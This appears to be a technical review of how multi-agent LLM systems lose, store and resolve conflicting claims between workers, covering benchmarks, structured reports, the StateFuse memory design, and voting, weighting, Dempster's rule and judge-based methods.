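| Conflicting opinions or research | Sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the different views neutrally |

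The CorpX figures could fall into several of these types. If the lenders' presentation includes a subsidiary that the annual report leaves out, the figures are complementary. If it gives a forecast made before the year closed, its figure is outdated. If someone mistyped the number, it would count as misinformation, even though nobody meant to mislead.

Some of the expected answers would hide the conflict. A system is supposed to ignore a source it recognises as false, and mentioning an outdated figure is optional. Leaving out the rejected claim is still a silent merge, even if the system chose correctly. A developer who wants readers to know about every conflict would need to change both rules.

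Cattan and colleagues had experts label 458 search questions, each with about nine web pages, by the type of conflict between the pages. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time. Telling models the correct type increased the share of answers that followed the expected form by about 24 percentage points on average. The models could therefore write suitable answers in most cases, but often didn't recognise which kind was needed.

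In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper option called a decision model, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They compared 11 decision models with two ordinary language models on 406 of the same questions.

| System | Correct type | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 decision models | 50.0% to 67.0% | $0 to $0.41 |
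| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 |

Ten of the 11 decision models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more accurate than eight of them. When Khatri and colleagues sent Gemini 3.8 Flash the quarter of questions that a decision model was least sure about, eight of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With only 406 questions, the test could have missed a difference of a few points.

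It is less clear how much the predicted types improve the final answers. One model acting as judge found that 91.6% of answers had the expected form when the writer received a type predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 87.9% without one. A second judge found no improvement.

All the systems had trouble with misinformation, the type closest to two incompatible revenue figures. The original collection has only five examples, so Khatri and colleagues created more by changing one page in each of 96 questions to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models identified between 7.3% and 66.7%. The decision models usually gave misinformation a higher probability when a false page was present, even when they chose another type, so a developer could set a lower threshold for misinformation.

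Shuffling the pages also changed the predicted type for 5.4% to 42.1% of questions, depending on the decision model. Some models changed their answers even when the input stayed the same, but for at most 9.4% of questions. Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that the models relied on clues in the text to recognise outdated pages. A worker's summary might omit those clues.

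### Estimating confidence from the structure of a disagreement

When several workers answer the same question, how they disagree can help predict whether the majority is right. A simple vote gives every three-to-two split a confidence of 60%, whether the two workers in the minority found a document that the others missed or made a weak argument from the same evidence.

Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tried to capture these differences. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, with instructions to reason in different styles, independently answered 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Whenever they disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and assessed six features:

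- how much evidence the majority and minority shared
- how much new information the minority introduced
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how confident the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

The best version of DiscoUQ combines these features with the size of the majority in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability:

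P(majority is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x values are the features, and the b values are weights learned from questions with known answers.

Jiang compared it with counting votes and with a model that read all five answers and then gave its own answer and confidence. The comparison used two measures. AUC here shows how well a method's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration error measures how far confidence differs from actual accuracy:

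ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, the N answers are split into ten groups by confidence. Group b contains n_b answers, and the other two terms are its accuracy and average confidence.

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| Model that reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| DiscoUQ | 0.802 | 0.036 |

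DiscoUQ's main advantage is its calibration. Its lead in AUC over the model that read all the answers is small, and that model did better when the five workers were most divided, with 0.736 against 0.711. Reading the full arguments may be more useful than a few scores when there is no clear majority. The calibration comparison also somewhat favours DiscoUQ, because it had been trained on questions with known answers.

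One of the clearer patterns was that the majority was right more often when the copies shared evidence. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, the majority was right in 60.3% of cases when the copies used much the same evidence and diverged only at the end. It was right in 25.0% when they used mostly different evidence, but that group had only eight questions.

An orchestrator could rarely apply DiscoUQ to ordinary reports because the method needs several workers to answer the same closed question, and an orchestrator usually gives each worker a different part of the task. It could, however, take one disputed claim, such as CorpX's revenue, and ask several workers to choose between $412 million and $437 million using the same documents. Jiang did not test this, and DiscoUQ would estimate only how likely the majority is to be right, without identifying which document contains the error.

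### Conflicts that the reports do not reveal

A system can't find a contradiction by comparing its workers' reports if the reports omit one of the conflicting claims. When Zhang and colleagues required delegation, the reports omitted a claim in about three quarters of the conflicts. To find those conflicts, the system would have to compare the sources themselves or record conflicts in a shared memory while the workers read.

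A detector also can't find an error that all the workers share. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem in single models. The researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly and separated the errors it made every time from those that varied. A method that looks for disagreement among the answers detected the varying errors well, with AUC scores between 0.82 and 0.92. On the repeated errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about as well as guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

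Using a different model can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. Both models are old, and Tan and colleagues tested them on general knowledge questions, not on questions about documents. If the annual report itself contained the wrong revenue figure, two different models could both read it correctly and report the same error.

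## How can conflicting claims be kept intact until the final report?

A detector can compare only the claims that reach it, so to keep both revenue figures, a developer has to change what workers pass on or where they store it. Some developers want agents to share their full records, while others want short summaries that keep the orchestrator's context clear.

### The case for full records

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents should share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of an agent's work, including its tool calls and their results.

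In Yan's example, one worker builds the background for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first misreads its assignment and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit. Copying the user's request into each assignment would not be enough, because the later conversation and the orchestrator's tool calls have usually added more information. Even well-informed workers can make conflicting choices if they run in parallel without seeing each other's. Yan therefore recommended defaulting to a single agent that works through the task in sequence. A write-up of a later session with Yan, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which critical information gets lost.

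Yan acknowledges that agents cannot always see everything, because context windows are limited. For very long tasks, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress an agent's history into its key details, events and decisions. Yan calls this hard to get right, and Cognition fine-tuned a smaller model to do it. A compressed history is still a summary, so it could omit the $437 million, as worker B's report did.

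The argument is mainly about conflicting decisions, not conflicting findings. A developer would want to prevent two workers from separately choosing visual styles that clash. But the buyer needs to know that the CorpX figures conflict, because the documents themselves disagree. If worker B could read worker A's full record, it might notice the difference and report it, or it might drop its own figure and adopt worker A's, as agents often did in the conformity experiments.

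### The case for short summaries

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes a model's attention as a limited resource. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token can draw on every other token, so n tokens form n² pairs. As the text grows, the model has more pairs to track and recalls details less accurately. Anthropic advises giving a model the smallest set of useful tokens the task requires. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens while exploring but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000.

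If five workers each use 40,000 tokens, their full records total 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the orchestrator's entire context in Anthropic's 2025 research system. Their summaries would total 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a case where full records did reach an orchestrator. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four workers restructuring part of a program in Claude Code. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned one worker's raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status. The same thing happened at a second check. The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn, whether or not they were still useful.

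Garg concludes that workers are useful mainly for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context and secondarily for saving time. He presents this as a belief based on one incident. He had no exact token counts for each call, and the claim that the status checks used more tokens than the workers' duplicated effort came from the orchestrator's own assessment of its mistake. The incident also involved unfiltered logs that nobody needed, so it is weak evidence against passing on a few extra figures with their sources.

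Anthropic warns that an agent that cuts too much when summarizing its own history can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". It recommends first tuning the instructions until the summary captures everything relevant, and only then trimming the summary.

### How both positions have changed

Ten months after the first essay, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using several multi-agent designs. In most of them, extra agents contribute information or advice while a single agent makes the changes. Yan still advises developers to share as much context as possible, but one of the most successful designs uses a reviewing agent that works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context. Yan says starting this way helps because the reviewer has less text to process and has to question choices that the coding agent took for granted. The reviewer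 checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The essay gives no figures comparing reviewers with and without shared context.

In another design, a cheaper model consults a stronger one. Cognition found it reasonable to send the stronger model a copy of the whole context, because the cheaper model might leave out something important if it chose what to send. Yan's list of open problems includes how a worker can raise a discovery that should change other workers' tasks, and how to transfer context "without drowning the receiver".

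Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) describes teams whose agents lost context at each handoff, and recommends dividing work by the information it requires, so that an agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. According to the guide, separate contexts are most useful when a worker has clear criteria for what to extract. In its customer-support example, a worker reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns 50 to 100 tokens with the order's status and purchase date. Workers rarely have such criteria for contradictions between documents, because nobody knows in advance which figures will conflict.

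Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck and notes that critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several handoffs. For research in which agents build on one another's findings, it suggests a store that all of them can read from and write to. It warns that these agents may duplicate work, pursue contradictory approaches or keep responding to one another without making progress. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator and workers for most purposes.

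Claude Code has a feature that combines both approaches. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a worker called a fork inherits the entire conversation but returns only its final result. This should reduce misunderstandings about the task, but the fork can still omit or distort a finding when it reports back.

Neither side has published a controlled test of how its approach affects contradictions. The legal study did not settle this either, because none of its three policies sent the workers' full records to the orchestrator. In HiddenBench, groups did much better when every agent had to post all its facts, but those facts fit into a few short statements.

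### Worker reports with fixed fields

A developer could keep reports short but require certain information for every important claim. Worker B's entry for CorpX's revenue might look like this:

| Field | Worker B's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | CorpX's total revenue for the financial year ending 31 December 2025, including all subsidiaries |
| Value | $437 million |
| Source | Presentation to lenders, page 9 |
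| Date | 14 November 2025 |
| Confidence | High that the page gives this figure, low that it is final |
| Contrary evidence | None found in the assigned files, but a note on the page calls the figure a forecast |

Suppose worker A's entry gives $412 million for the same year and the same subsidiaries, from an annual report dated March 2026. The orchestrator can now tell that the definitions match and that the higher figure dates from before the year ended, which it couldn't tell from worker B's original line, "2025 revenue: $437 million". Splitting the confidence entry in two also helps, because a single score of 90% could refer to whether the worker read the page correctly or to whether the number is right.

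The field for contrary evidence is useful in fewer cases, because a worker can fill it in only if it has read both claims. In the legal study, when delegation was required, a single worker had read both claims in little more than a third of the pairs that workers read. For the rest, each worker could truthfully have written "none found", so something else would have had to compare their entries.

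Fixed fields also don't help if the worker never creates an entry. To prevent this, the orchestrator could give every worker a list of figures to report whenever they appear, such as revenue, profit and number of employees. That would cover the CorpX conflict, but not one about a figure missing from the list. A longer list would take up more context. At roughly 100 tokens per entry, a typical summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens has room for only 10 to 20 claims.

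This approach remains a proposal. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to test structured reports and to check whether keeping both claims together improves detection. The closest evidence is discouraging. In Liu's experiment with notes, asking agents to record their evidence made little difference.

Workers could also save their detailed findings to files and send the orchestrator a short summary with a reference to each file. Anthropic recommends this in an appendix to its 2025 account of the research system, partly to prevent information loss as material passes through several agents. The orchestrator can open a file only when it needs the details. In Claude Code, it can also resume most finished workers, which keep their full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. For example, it could message worker B to check whether the presentation gave a revenue figure, without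 loading the whole transcript. But it will open the file or message the worker only if it has already detected a possible problem.

### Overlapping assignments and access to the sources

Another option is to make it more likely that one agent reads both documents. Garg recommends giving tasks to the same worker when they require the same background knowledge, after two of his workers each had to learn the same part of the program. Under that rule, one worker would get all the documents about CorpX's finances, including the annual report and the lenders' presentation.

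If the orchestrator can't tell which documents belong together, it can assign some of them more than once. Suppose it distributes documents at random among five workers. If each document goes to one worker, the chance that the same worker gets both revenue documents is 1 in 5, or 20%. If each document goes to two different workers, the chance that at least one worker gets both is

1 − C(3,2) / C(5,2) = 1 − 3/10 = 70%

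C(5,2) is the number of ways to choose two workers from five, and C(3,2) is the number of ways to choose two from the three who did not get the first document. But the workers have to read twice as much, and a worker who has both documents may still not report both figures. In the legal study, workers who had read both claims left out at least one about half the time.

The third option is to let the orchestrator open the sources itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this together with overlapping assignments, because their optional policy permitted both. The two GPT models' gains under that policy seem to come from source access, but the third model's results are less clear.

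Claude Haiku 5.5 relied more on its workers. Their reports contained both claims in 37.0% of cases when delegation was optional, compared with 30.8% when it was required, even though the agents had read both claims less often. The orchestrator's own reading raised the share of cases in which it had both claims from 37.0% to only 37.7%. How Haiku divided the work may therefore have mattered more than access to the sources. It is unclear how often its assignments overlapped, and a direct test would have to change one of these features at a time.

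### How StateFuse stores a contradiction

Even if both workers report their figures, the system's memory can lose one of them. Many memory systems keep one value for each item and replace it when a new one arrives. If worker A reports $412 million and worker B later reports $437 million, the second figure overwrites the first. If worker B had finished first, the system would have kept $412 million instead.

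Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, describe a memory that keeps both. It uses an established method for combining copies of a database that several computers have changed independently. For CorpX, it would work as follows:

1. Each worker adds entries to a permanent history. An entry can be a piece of evidence, a claim, a retraction of an earlier claim, or a decision. Nobody can edit or delete an entry.
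2. Every claim has a key that identifies its subject and property, such as "CorpX" and "revenue for financial year 2025". The claim also includes its value, confidence, time, evidence and provenance.
3. The system merges the workers' histories by taking every entry that appears in at least one of them.
4. It sets aside retracted claims and groups the rest by key. If a property can have only one value but the group contains two different ones, the system creates a conflict object that lists both.
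5. When an agent needs an answer, a component called the resolver either picks one of the listed claims or abstains. Its choice affects that answer only and leaves the history unchanged.

The merge in the third step is a set union:

merge(O₁, O₂) = O₁ ∪ O₂

The union of the two workers' sets of entries, O₁ and O₂, is the same in either order, and adding the same entry again changes nothing, so it doesn't matter which worker finishes first or whether the system receives a report twice.

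Before creating conflict objects, StateFuse applies rules that the developer sets for whether each property can have several values, as "board member" can, and which values count as equal. For example, a rule could treat $412 million and $412,000,000 as equal. But the method depends on consistent keys. If the workers file their figures under different names, StateFuse creates no conflict object. The keys also have to include each figure's period and definition, or compatible figures will look contradictory.

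The resolver can be a language model, but it must choose from the listed claims. If it returns a blended figure, such as $425 million, StateFuse rejects the answer and leaves the conflict unresolved. An orchestrator could still write a blended figure in its final report.

StateFuse also allows two kinds of correction. An agent can retract one particular entry by its identifier, or it can retract a value wherever it appears under a given key. The claims that remain active are

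A = {c : id(c) ∉ R_id and ref(c) ∉ R_ref}

Here id(c) identifies the individual entry, and ref(c) identifies its combination of key and value. R_id and R_ref are the sets of retracted entries and retracted combinations. If CorpX confirms that $437 million was only a forecast, retracting the combination also suppresses the figure when another worker reports it later. In a test with 13 corrections, retracting combinations worked every time, while retracting entries worked in 10 cases and failed when the exact identifier was unavailable. However, retracting a combination by mistake would also suppress later reports that support the value.

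### The same accuracy, but different information

Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with three simpler kinds of memory. The first overwrites old values. The second, a raw log, keeps every entry but does not mark conflicts. The third, a multi-value memory, keeps all the current values under the same key but lacks StateFuse's rules for corrections and decisions.

The evaluation used 282 questions with conflicting facts from MemoryAgentBench, an existing test of agents' memory, and 50 new artificial tasks in which an agent had to act on the contents of its memory. Every method had the same budget for checking facts before acting. The table shows the results on the questions when the system always picked an answer. It also shows the success rates on the tasks with and without a cautious resolver, which abstains when the evidence for the competing claims is close.

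| Memory | Correct answers | Conflicts exposed | Task success, without caution | Task success, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 97.5% | 0% | 60% | Not tested |
| Raw log | 97.5% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Multi-value | 97.5% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| StateFuse | 97.5% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

All four were equally accurate on the questions, largely because the benchmark often treats the latest fact as correct, and overwriting keeps the latest fact. But with parallel workers, the last report to arrive may contain the oldest information. If worker B finishes after worker A, an overwriting memory keeps the November forecast and discards the final figure from March.

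The tie is one reason Volkov and colleagues do not claim that StateFuse improves accuracy. They gave the simpler memories the same rules for choosing an answer, so that a better resolver could not give StateFuse an advantage. With those rules, the multi-value memory matched StateFuse on both accuracy and exposed conflicts. StateFuse adds a clearer record of contradictions and more ways to correct them.

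The cautious resolver lowered accuracy to 64.9% for StateFuse and the other memories that had one. False certainty, the share of all questions that received a wrong answer instead of an abstention, fell from 2.5% to 2.1%. This meant 92 fewer correct answers and one fewer wrong answer. Every question in this set had a definite answer, so abstaining could never count as correct. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

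Caution worked much better on the artificial tasks. An agent that overwrote conflicting values succeeded in 60% of them and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. Keeping both values raised success to 80%, and adding the cautious resolver, which abstained when the values were too close to call, raised it to 100%. The raw log did as well as StateFuse, which suggests that the resolver needed access to both values but not an explicit conflict object.

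These tasks were so simple that every cautious method scored perfectly, so they cannot show which is best. Volkov and colleagues also left comparisons using live language models out of their main results. The experiments therefore do not show whether an orchestrator that receives a conflict object will mention it in a report. Seeing the two figures side by side might help the orchestrator, since orchestrators in the legal study usually missed conflicts between claims from different workers.

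StateFuse also cannot recover a claim that no worker submits. A developer could reduce this risk by having workers record important figures as they read, before they write their summaries.

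## When can the system settle a disagreement by itself, and how?

An orchestrator can apply a rule to choose between two conflicting claims. It can count the workers behind each claim, give some workers more weight, ask a judge model to choose, write a new answer from all the reports, or let the workers debate. It can also go back to the source or run a test. Researchers have mostly tested such rules by giving several models the same question with a known answer. None of the experiments in this section used an orchestrator whose workers had read different documents.

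### Counting votes

The case for majority voting rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter answers a yes-or-no question independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If three voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

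p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three workers are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the 34.3% chance that all three are right plus the 44.1% chance that exactly two are. With five such workers, the vote is right 83.7% of the time. Voting makes things worse if the workers are usually wrong. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

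These figures describe the system before it has seen any votes. An orchestrator with a conflict already knows that the workers disagree, so it needs the probability that the majority is right given a 2-to-1 split. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, that is

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

When p is 70%, the majority in a 2-to-1 split is right only 70% of the time, the same as one worker alone, because one vote on each side cancels out and leaves a single vote. A unanimous group of three is right 92.7% of the time, and the 78.4% is an average over both cases. Only the margin matters, so the majority in a 3-to-2 or even a 51-to-50 split is also 70% likely to be right.

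Correlated errors make a majority vote even less reliable. Suppose workers A and C both read CorpX's annual report, and half the time this leads C to the same answer as A, right or wrong, while the rest of the time C answers independently. If A and C outvote worker B, the chance that they are right falls from 70% to about 57%. If C always gives the same answer as A, it falls to 50%, because there is only one independent answer on each side.

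Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, express this loss as a number of effective independent voters. For three voters, it is

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the workers' correctness. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. At a correlation of 0.3, three workers count as about 1.9 independent ones. The general formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), never exceeds 1/ρ, so at the same correlation a hundred workers count as only about 3.3.

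In practice, the model in the minority is often right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,754 questions from six standard tests to three models from different companies. The models answered alone, then debated for two rounds. They ended in a 2-to-1 split on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

This is close to the 30% in the example with three independent workers, but that is partly a coincidence, because here the debate had already changed some votes and the models differed in ability. The rate also varied by test, from 14.0% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, to 47.0% on common-sense questions. The paper counts the majority as right in the other 511 splits, although both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two options. The majority was therefore right in at most 53% of the splits on common-sense questions.

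### Giving some workers more weight

A vote can take account of differences in ability. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for a worker who is right with probability x on questions with K possible answers:

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

The system adds up the weights of the workers that gave each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A worker that guesses at random has a weight of 0. On yes-or-no questions, a worker that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The more accurate worker therefore outweighs two of the less accurate ones (1.69 in total) but not three (2.54).

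If the workers' errors are independent, no other way of combining their answers is more accurate on average than a vote weighted according to each worker's accuracy. When all the workers are equally accurate, their votes get equal weight, so a plain majority vote is best. A developer who runs several copies of one model therefore has little to gain from weighting.

To calculate the weights, a system has to know how accurate each worker is, which normally requires many questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the workers agree with one another, which they call second-order information. On yes-or-no questions, two independent workers with accuracies a and b agree with probability

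ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose workers A and B agree on 74% of past questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these rates are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, so the system can work them out without knowing any of the correct answers.

Patterns of agreement can also break ties. In one of the paper's examples, two workers are always right and two guess. A plain vote is right 87.5% of the time, because the two guessers sometimes agree on the wrong answer and force a tie. A rule that also uses the workers' usual patterns of agreement is right every time.

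The gains on real tests were smaller. With four models, including GPT-4o, the estimated weights raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, from 89.32% to 90.37%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17.23% to 24.79%. The best single model scored 91.02% on the full test, higher than any of the combinations, but a developer without the correct answers might not know which model was best.

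If two workers make the same mistakes, their frequent agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. The method also needs the same workers to answer many questions. An orchestrator with one disputed revenue figure and newly started workers has no such history unless the developer has kept records for each model and type of task.

The system can also weight each worker's vote by its stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which this worked slightly better than equal votes, but only after the researchers corrected for the models' general overconfidence.

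### How a formula can turn conflict into certainty

If workers give a probability for each possible answer, a system can combine the probabilities with a formula such as Dempster's rule, which engineers use to merge evidence from several sensors. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that the rule can produce absurd results when sources conflict, and he returned to the problem in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

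In Zadeh's example, two doctors examine a patient. The first gives a 99% probability of meningitis and 1% of a brain tumour. The second gives 99% for concussion and 1% for a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies each of the first doctor's probabilities by each of the second's:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, incompatible | 0.0099, incompatible |
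| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, incompatible | 0.0001, both say tumour |

The rule then discards the incompatible combinations and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. In general,

m(A) = [1 / (1 − K)] Σ m₁(B) m₂(C)

The sum runs over all pairs B and C that have exactly A in common, m₁ and m₂ are the two sources' degrees of belief, and K is the total for the incompatible pairs. Here K is 0.9999, so the combined belief in a tumour is 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, or certainty, even though both doctors considered a tumour very unlikely.

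The same could happen with CorpX. Suppose worker A gives a 99% probability to $412 million, worker B gives 99% to $437 million, and each gives the remaining 1% to $425 million. Dempster's rule would then give $425 million a probability of 100%.

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If both doctors are completely reliable, meningitis and concussion are impossible, and only a tumour is left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities that contain the same zeros gives the same result.

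The usual remedy is to allow for a source being unreliable. If the system treats each doctor's opinion as having a 10% chance of being uninformative, Dempster's rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to a tumour, and leaves 5% unassigned. The answer is now sensible, but it depends on the 10%, which somebody has to estimate.

Other replies change the rule. One version leaves out the scaling and keeps the 0.9999 as a measure of conflict, which may be a sign that the true answer is not on the list. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and it gives 98% to "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for statistical software, models the two doctors in a way that gives the same result as the disjunctive rule.

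A developer who uses Dempster's rule should at least save K, because after the scaling, an answer that comes from almost total conflict can look exactly like one from almost total agreement.

### Choosing one answer or writing a new one

Many disagreements are about long answers, which a system cannot easily combine by counting or multiplying. Instead, it can have a judge model select the best answer, or have a model combine the answers into a new one. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) argue that a team of different models is worth having only if the system can recognise the team's best answers, a constraint they call the selection bottleneck.

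Their model uses a number s for the judge's skill. A judge that chooses at random has an s of 0, and one that always chooses the best answer has an s of 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

s × team best + (1 − s) × team mean

The team mean is the average quality of the workers' answers. The team best is the average quality of the best answer to each task, which may come from a different worker each time. Using the team beats using the best single model if s is above the threshold

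s* = (best single model − team mean) / (team best − team mean)

Suppose the best single model scores 0.70, the team mean is 0.60, and the team best is 0.85. The threshold is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. A judge with a skill of 0.8 brings the team to 0.80, but one with a skill of 0.2 brings it to only 0.65, so the developer would do better to use the single model.

To test this, Maryanskyy and colleagues gave 42 tasks to a team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included coding, mathematics, summaries, policy questions and fiction. In one condition, a panel of three other models chose one of the three answers. In another, the team members voted for the best answer. In the third, Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer from all three. Judges then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the judges found the two equally good.

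| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel selects one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Team members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| A model writes a new answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges were the same models that had selected the winning answers, so they were partly confirming their own choices. With independent judges, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were much smaller. The paper reports that the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, but those percentages match how much the gaps between methods shrank. For example, the gap between selection and synthesis fell from 0.631 to 0.299, or 53%.

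Selection barely helped a team of three copies of Claude Opus, which had a win rate of 0.512. The independent judges called every comparison in this condition a tie. A judge can't improve the result by choosing among equally good candidates.

Synthesis may have done poorly both because blending can weaken a good answer and because Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote all the synthesized answers. A fairer test would have the same model write both the synthesis and the answer it is compared with.

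More importantly, these win rates measure which answer the judges preferred, not whether it was true. A well-written report on CorpX with the wrong revenue figure could beat a clumsier one with the right figure. No humans checked the judges' preferences.

An orchestrator also cannot usually adopt one worker's entire report. If worker A covered sales and worker B covered loans, choosing worker A's report would discard everything about CorpX's debts. The orchestrator could instead select one of the two revenue figures, as StateFuse's resolver does, and synthesize the rest. Maryanskyy and colleagues did not test this combination, but it would at least prevent the orchestrator from inventing a figure between the two.

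### Judging the arguments behind a split vote

A judge model can also read the workers' reasoning and decide whether to overrule the majority. In the experiment by He, Qiao and colleagues, GPT-4o read the records of the 686 split debates and overruled the majority correctly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94. This lowered accuracy across all 1,754 questions by 1.37 percentage points.

Their alternative, also called Minority Sentinel, is a small statistical classifier. Like DiscoUQ, it estimates from features of the disagreement whether the majority is right. The features include how often agents changed their positions, whether the minority held firm and brought in new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. The classifier overturns the majority only when the estimated probability that the minority is right passes a threshold. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong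 ones, for a gain of

(39 − 9) / 1,754 = 1.71 percentage points

The classifier was most useful in mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct. Seven of the nine mistakes came from science and technology questions. The classifier also kept the majority's answer in 136 of the 175 cases where the minority was right, because the researchers had set it to be cautious.

The 1.71-point gain may be too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests using the same results they then reported. With the best single threshold for all tests, the gain was 1.08 points. The system also relies partly on a language model, since GPT-4o supplied 8 of its 22 features. Without those features, the gain was 1.43 points.

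Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, kept the judge model but gave it a narrower task. Their system, AgentAuditor, works in four steps:

1. It splits each worker's reasoning into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, so that the workers' reasoning forms a tree. Shared reasoning becomes the trunk, and each disagreement becomes a fork.
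3. At a fork, an auditor model receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It checks the facts, the logic, the assumptions and whether the branch respects the question, then picks a branch.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can keep a second branch alive in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, three workers calculate how many pizzas to buy. One adds cheese slices to pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts a person who isn't eating. Both mistakes are easy to miss in a full solution, but they stand out when the auditor compares the workers' solutions at the step where they diverge.

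The auditor's training also matters, because an ordinary model tends to favour the branch that more workers support. The researchers therefore trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, balanced so that the number of supporters was not a reliable clue to which branch was correct.

The table compares four methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It separates problems where the majority was right from those where only a minority was right.

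| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads the full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor also used about half as many tokens as the other two model-based methods, because the auditor did not read the full solutions. Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, it beat voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points. But on a set of competition problems, when only a minority of agents was right, its lead over the ordinary judge was much smaller, at 81.8% to 72.7%. All the models were small and are now old. The strongest of them already solved over 92% of the school problems by voting, and AgentAuditor improved on that by less than one point.

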